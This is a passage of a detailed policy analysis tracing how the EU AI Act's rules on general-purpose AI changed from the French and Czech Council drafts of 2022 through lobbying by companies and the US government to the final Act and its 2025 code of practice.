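That is right about the paperwork, but Article 4c also obliged providers to act against trends of misuse. OpenAI can do so by closing accounts, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The exemption for small and medium-sized enterprises would have protected many open-source companies, though it is less clear that a loose collaboration of researchers counts as an enterprise. The civil society letter does not address this problem. Its signatories wrote that only a handful of makers exist and that all are very well-resourced, yet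 their examples include BLOOM, a language model that came out of such a collaboration.

OpenAI's objection about innovation was more specific than those of the trade associations. The Act required a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification", and OpenAI feared that this would delay safety improvements, such as an update to catch new forms of hate speech. It asked for what seems a reasonable exception, covering safety changes that a provider does not expect to cause harm, with a duty to undo them and reassess if they do.

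Organisations that claimed to represent small firms were on both sides of the debate. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology companies, argued for duties on makers in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*. It made much the same case as ALLAI, and added that small firms mostly rent large models because they cannot afford to train their own, and so cannot write complete technical documentation or vouch for the maker's risk management. At a discussion recorded in SME Europe's *AI Regulation and its Impact on SMEs*, Irina Orssich, a Commission official, also said that one reason to cover general-purpose AI was that users might be unable to comply.

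Sebastiano Toffaletti, the Alliance's secretary general, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some firms in its network to sign the BSA statement. The Alliance advised the firms not to, because it saw no benefit for small companies or start-ups.

Allied for Startups, a network of start-up associations whose sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, did sign. It answered that sponsors have no voting rights, that it forms its positions in consultation with its member associations, and that "many European startups are in the scope, too". The sponsorship is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show who wrote the position. The claim about scope is weak when checked against the French text, because only a start-up that had outgrown France's exemption for smaller companies would have had a maker's duties. A small company building a hiring tool on GPT-3 stood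 to gain from the French articles.

To support its own argument about hidden influence, the Alliance cited a July 2022 complaint by three members of the Parliament about "covert misleading ways" in which large companies lobby through groups that claim to represent small ones. But Schyns says the complaint was about the debate on the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, and reports no public follow-up.

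### The American non-paper

The US government set out its views in the *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions*. A non-paper is an unofficial document that does not formally commit its author. General-purpose AI is one of the document's ten headings, and most of the text concerns other matters, including police cooperation, technical standards and access to source code.

The US government asked the EU to separate the responsibilities and liability of a system's "original manufacturer" from those of the "users" who develop it into high-risk AI. The Act calls such a user, for example a start-up, a provider. The US strongly urged the Czech presidency to reconsider the French presidency's Articles 4a and 4b, because requiring all makers to meet the risk-management obligations would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". A maker might know little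 about how or in what context customers later use its system. The US also objected that the articles imposed duties without considering how much control a particular maker has over the risky use.

"All" is an overstatement, because France's draft included exemptions and already gave makers and downstream companies different duties. Like the US government, the ten civil society groups wanted duties to follow control. They reached the opposite result because they meant control over the model, which the maker has, while the US government meant control over its use, which lies mainly with the customer. Preventing a biased hiring tool requires both kinds of control. The American argument is a good reason to keep duties on the start-up, but it does not explain how the start-up could correct training data it has never seen.

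The non-paper was also the main source of the objection about trade secrets. The US government wanted Articles 4b(5) and 4c removed to the extent that they required makers to disclose confidential information or let others use their intellectual property. If the EU did not intend this, the US wanted it to say so, and wanted any disclosure to be paid for and to comply with international obligations.

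Article 4b(5) already protected trade secrets "as appropriate", and EURACTIV's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* (2022) mentioned such safeguards when it reported the American objection. The phrase is vague enough to justify the request for clarification, but it hardly justifies deletion. Deleting the provision would have left the start-up dependent on OpenAI's goodwill, as it was under Slovenia's draft.

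The request about Article 4c is odd because the article did not require anyone to disclose anything, and deleting it would have removed the exemption OpenAI was relying on.

The Czech industry letter proposed leaving the sharing of information to the market, arguing that developers have a commercial interest in helping their customers. As a fallback, it suggested giving companies that deploy high-risk systems a right to demand a written agreement from the developer, but only if the developer had agreed to supply its system for a high-risk use. OpenAI refused to support hiring decisions, so it would have had no commercial interest in helping customers who used its system for them, and no obligation to give those customers a written agreement.

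Schyns dates the non-paper to September 2022, while EURACTIV reports that it was dated October and went to selected officials in some EU capitals and to the Commission. The text refers to the second part of the third Czech redraft as still to come, so American officials probably wrote it in September and sent it some weeks later. By the time Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) appeared on 24 October, the Czech presidency had proposed that the Commission adapt the obligations later.

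EURACTIV also reports that the non-paper repeats many ideas, and some of the wording, from feedback the US government sent to EU lawmakers in March 2022. This was before France proposed its articles, so the general US position cannot have begun as a reaction to them.

In their joint roadmap of 1 December, the two sides acknowledged that they "may have different views" on who is responsible for assessing risks, whether anyone should have a legal duty to set up a risk management system, and the balance between regulation and voluntary measures. Schyns reads the first item as a thinly veiled reference to general-purpose AI. The non-paper makes this reading plausible, but the passage does not mention such systems. The items could equally reflect a broader disagreement, since the American risk management framework was voluntary for every kind of AI.

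## The Czech text, the Council's general approach of December 2022 and what followed

When Czechia took over the Council presidency in July 2022, it did not at first change the French articles. On 5 July it held a policy debate on some of the main open issues: the definition of AI, the classification of high-risk systems, governance and enforcement, and the national security exclusion. General-purpose AI was not among them. The second compromise text, which the working party discussed on 20 July, still applied France's selection of high-risk requirements directly to makers of general-purpose AI. Governments could comment in writing until 2 September. One set of comments, in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), appears to come from Italy. It discusses police use of biometric identification at length but does not comment on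 Articles 4a to 4c.

### The redraft of 23 September

On 23 September the presidency circulated the part of its third text on general-purpose AI. Such systems stayed in the Act, but the high-risk requirements no longer applied to them directly. The Commission would first have to assess the likely impact and then adopt an implementing act (a detailed rule made under powers the law gives it) setting out how the requirements should apply. In its covering note, the presidency explained that it wanted to tailor the requirements to these systems' characteristics, taking account of technical feasibility and market developments.

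This was a respectable reason, because the French text would have required OpenAI to consider GPT-3's accuracy in every possible high-risk use, and France had not explained how. Under the Czech text, the Commission could have named particular tests, or told OpenAI to publish its results and let the start-up judge whether GPT-3 was good enough for ranking applicants. It could also have weakened the requirements until they hardly mattered, because the text set no minimum.

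The redraft made the exemptions slightly stricter. Under the French draft, makers that ruled out high-risk uses had to act only on "statistically significant trends" of misuse. The Czech version required them to act on any market misuse they detected or heard about, with measures in proportion to its scale and seriousness. A single start-up selling a biased hiring tool would now be enough to require action. The presidency also amended the exemption for small and medium-sized firms to stop large companies from avoiding Article 4b through a smaller partner or linked company.

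The Czech text allowed but did not oblige the Commission to adopt another implementing act, on the information that makers must give downstream providers. In the Council of the European Union's *BE comments on second part of third compromise proposal on AIA* (2022), dated 10 October, Belgium backed a Danish proposal to make this act compulsory within 18 months of the law's entry into force. Where trade secrets prevented makers from sharing information with downstream providers, only the authorities would see the sensitive material. The downstream provider could refer to the maker's conformity assessment through the EU database and would not have to begin its own "from scratch".

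FLI's articles had included nothing like this. The start-up could have relied on OpenAI's checks of the training data, for example, and concentrated on its own product. It would still have needed to test that product, because a general assessment of GPT-3 shows little about how a particular hiring tool ranks women.

The presidency did not make the information act compulsory. But its fourth text, which the Council of the EU circulated on 19 October, adopted a smaller Danish and Belgian suggestion to let makers of general-purpose AI join regulatory sandboxes and apply voluntary codes of conduct. It also corrected an oversight in the third text by adding breaches of these makers' duties to the list of infringements that could lead to a fine.

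### What the ministers adopted

On 18 November the member states' ambassadors unanimously agreed to send the final Czech text to ministers without changes. Telecoms ministers adopted it as the Council's general approach on 6 December. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) places the Council's proposal "just after" that launch. The ministers' vote did come just after it, but the ambassadors had settled the wording twelve days before the launch, so the wording cannot have been a response to ChatGPT.

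The adopted text, Council of the EU document 14954/22, keeps France's definition. Since customers may use GPT-3 for high-risk purposes, OpenAI's duties would have started at different times:

| OpenAI's duties | When they start |
|---|---|
| Obey the Act's bans and disclosure rules | With the rest of the Act |
| Cooperate with downstream providers and give them necessary information | With the rest of the Act; the Commission may add details later |
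| Keep technical documentation for ten years | No separate date, but the duty to write the documentation comes later |
| Meet the high-risk requirements, as the Commission adapts them | When the implementing act applies |
| Assess its own conformity, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark, register and monitor GPT-3 | When the implementing act applies |

The Commission had to adopt the implementing act within 18 months of the law's entry into force. If it missed the deadline, the duties in the last two rows would not start, because the Council had provided no default rules.

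The Commission's original proposal had given companies two years to prepare for most of the Act. On that timetable, an implementing act adopted on time would have arrived before the high-risk rules applied to anyone. The Council had therefore mainly postponed the decision on what makers would have to do.

The Czech text also left unclear which requirements the Commission was supposed to adapt. France had selected some of the high-risk requirements, omitting logging and human oversight. The adopted Article 4b refers to the whole chapter of high-risk requirements, which includes both, while the covering note mentions only "certain requirements". Paragraph 6 adds to the confusion by providing that references to the chapter mean only the requirements in Article 4b, which itself refers back to the chapter. On its face, the Czech version started from a longer list than the French one and left the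 Commission to shorten it.

Little would have changed for the start-up at first, since it would have kept all its duties and its right to information from OpenAI. But until the implementing act applied, OpenAI would not have had to document its training data or examine it for bias, so the company might have had little information to share.

OpenAI could still have avoided Article 4b altogether by excluding "all high-risk uses" in good faith. France had written "any", and the change to "all" made it clearer that excluding most of them was not enough. The text also kept the "sufficient reasons" condition that OpenAI had complained about.

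Another reason for the implementing act, according to the covering note, was that the member states would "keep the final say". A committee of national officials votes on such acts, and a qualified majority can block the Commission's draft. The Parliament has no vote. The phrase slightly overstates the member states' power, since the committee cannot write its own draft. Still, the arrangement suited governments that had disagreed in May about whether to regulate general-purpose AI at all, because it put obligations into the law, as supporters wanted, while giving opponents another chance to limit them.

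### Did lobbying produce the delay?

In a February 2023 report for Corporate Europe Observatory, Schyns called the postponement "a win for Big Tech". Schyns wrote that the lobbying "certainly appears to have had the desired effect", but acknowledged that the Council's secrecy makes it hard to establish how this happened. In the online summary, Schyns wrote less cautiously that the "lobby blitz generated the desired results". The order of events in 2022 supports only part of this claim.

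| Date | In the Council | Companies and the US government |
|---|---|---|
| March to June | France proposes duties for makers (13 May); governments disagree about them (17 May) | The US sends feedback to EU lawmakers; Google argues its case in public; OpenAI meets Commission officials |
| July | The second Czech text keeps the French approach | Google sends the Commission its paper (11 July) |
| 2 September | Governments' written comments are due | |
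| September, day unknown | | OpenAI sends its white paper; US officials probably write their non-paper |
| 23 September | Czechia proposes the implementing act | |
| 27 September | | BSA and nine other associations publish their statement |
| 19 October | The fourth text makes small changes | |
| 7 November | | Czech industry and Microsoft send their open letter |
| 18 November | Ambassadors agree on the final text | |
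| 6 December | Ministers adopt it | |

The BSA statement and the Czech industry letter came too late to cause the September change. Both asked the EU to drop the rules on general-purpose AI, and the Council refused. Open Future wrote in December that these rules had not changed since late September, which is nearly right. The presidency made only a few changes, and the one on fines went against the companies.

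The American non-paper was probably too late as well. In it, U.S. Government officials treated the redraft of Articles 4a and 4b as still to come and objected to the phrase "digital sovereignty" in the article on standards, which the presidency replaced on 23 September. They evidently wrote without the new text. EURACTIV had seen the first part on 16 September, so the officials most likely wrote in the week before the redraft, when the governments' comments were already in. They referred to the presidency "modifying these articles" as if they already expected it to do so.

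The earlier contacts support Schyns's argument better. Google, OpenAI and the US government had made their views known by the summer, and Google's complaint that makers could not meet some requirements in practice resembles the presidency's concern with technical feasibility. Most of the known contacts were with the Commission, but the Commission took part in the Council's discussions. There may also have been meetings with no public record. Schyns points out that diplomats in the Council need not declare meetings with lobbyists, and that the French and Czech missions in Brussels did not answer questions. Facebook had told the Commission in October 2021 that it was in touch with member states about the Act.

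However, the implementing act has simpler explanations. The governments were divided, and the technical problem was real whether or not a company pointed it out. The presidency had also used implementing acts for other disputes. Its July text left the technical details of what counts as AI to an implementing act, and did the same for a rule on when a system's output is too minor a part of a decision for the system to be high-risk. An implementing act for general-purpose AI was therefore an obvious compromise for this presidency to propose.

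Lobbying may have made the governments more worried about feasibility, and a delay suited the companies better than the French text did. But the known evidence does not show that the companies asked for this solution or caused it.

Industry's reactions also suggest disappointment. BusinessEurope (2022), the European employers' federation, praised the Council's work on the definition of AI and on high-risk systems, but was "gravely troubled" that the Act would limit the use of AI in Europe. Schyns quotes its complaint that broad regulation of general-purpose systems "defies the logic of the EU's risk-based approach". A week after the vote, the German digital association Bitkom took the same view in its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022). But it wanted the law to guarantee enough cooperation for the final provider to comply, which is close to what Article 4b(5) required. Mozilla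 had the opposite worry, about the smaller firms downstream.

FLI's claim of success in May does not automatically apply to the general approach. The December text still gave makers duties of their own, but most of these now depended on a Commission decision.

### What became of Articles 4a to 4c

Members of the Parliament had been just as divided. According to Schyns, the Greens and the Left proposed in 2022 to treat every system with undetermined uses as high-risk. The liberal group Renew wanted original makers to meet only the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The right-wing ECR group proposed the main sentence of Slovenia's exemption almost word for word.

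ChatGPT made the question more urgent. In March 2023 the Parliament's two lead negotiators suggested classing systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all. In June the Parliament instead adopted a position that set separate rules for foundation models in a new Article 28b. These are models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Their makers would have to address reasonably foreseeable risks, such as those to health, fundamental rights and democracy. Makers of models that generate content would also have to disclose that a machine had produced it and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

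Corporate Europe Observatory attributes this more limited approach to lobbying. It counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament reported between January and mid-October 2023, and found that two-thirds were with companies and trade associations. The count shows who met the members, but not what persuaded them. Many members had from the start opposed treating all general-purpose systems as high-risk.

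In the final negotiations, a Council note put the Council's Article 4b beside the Parliament's Article 28b and described both as attempts to share responsibility more fairly. Microsoft told the governments that it preferred the Parliament's "more targeted approach" but wanted to remove the references to independent experts. France, which had introduced duties for makers of general-purpose AI models in 2022, now considered the proposed obligations too strict. By then it had hopes for Mistral AI, a French company founded in 2023 to build such models.

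The final Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules on general-purpose AI apply mainly to models, the trained components on which companies build systems. It defines general-purpose models by their ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", whatever their makers intend. All makers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. GPT-3 took about a thirtieth of that, so the maker of a new model of its size would normally have only the basic duties.

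Several ideas from 2022 survived in a different form:

| Idea in 2022 | In the final Act |
|---|---|
| Whoever gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider (Slovenia) | Kept |
| Makers document their technology and inform downstream providers (France, Czechia) | Kept for models, with protection for trade secrets and an exception for many open-source models |
| A definition based on what the technology can do (FLI and other civil society groups) | Kept |
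| Makers meet the high-risk requirements because of possible high-risk uses (France, Czechia) | Dropped in favour of separate duties for models |
| Makers escape their duties by ruling out high-risk uses (France, Czechia) | Dropped for models; a narrower version covers suppliers of AI systems |
| A blanket exemption for small and medium-sized makers (France, Czechia) | Dropped |
| An outside conformity assessment before sale (FLI) | Dropped |

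OpenAI would now have to give the start-up information about a model like GPT-3 even if OpenAI banned customers from using the model for hiring. The start-up would remain responsible for the hiring tool as the provider of a high-risk system.

The Commission did not write an implementing act on how the high-risk requirements apply to makers. Much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that makers can follow to show compliance with their own set of duties. The code also attracted heavy lobbying. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported that Corporate Europe Observatory had accused large companies of pressing the Commission to weaken the code, and that the US mission to the EU had written a letter opposing it.

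The duties for makers of new models have applied since 2 August 2025, while makers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine makers since 2 August 2026. That year FLI's Uuk commented on another implementing act, the Commission's draft rules for evaluations and enforcement proceedings.
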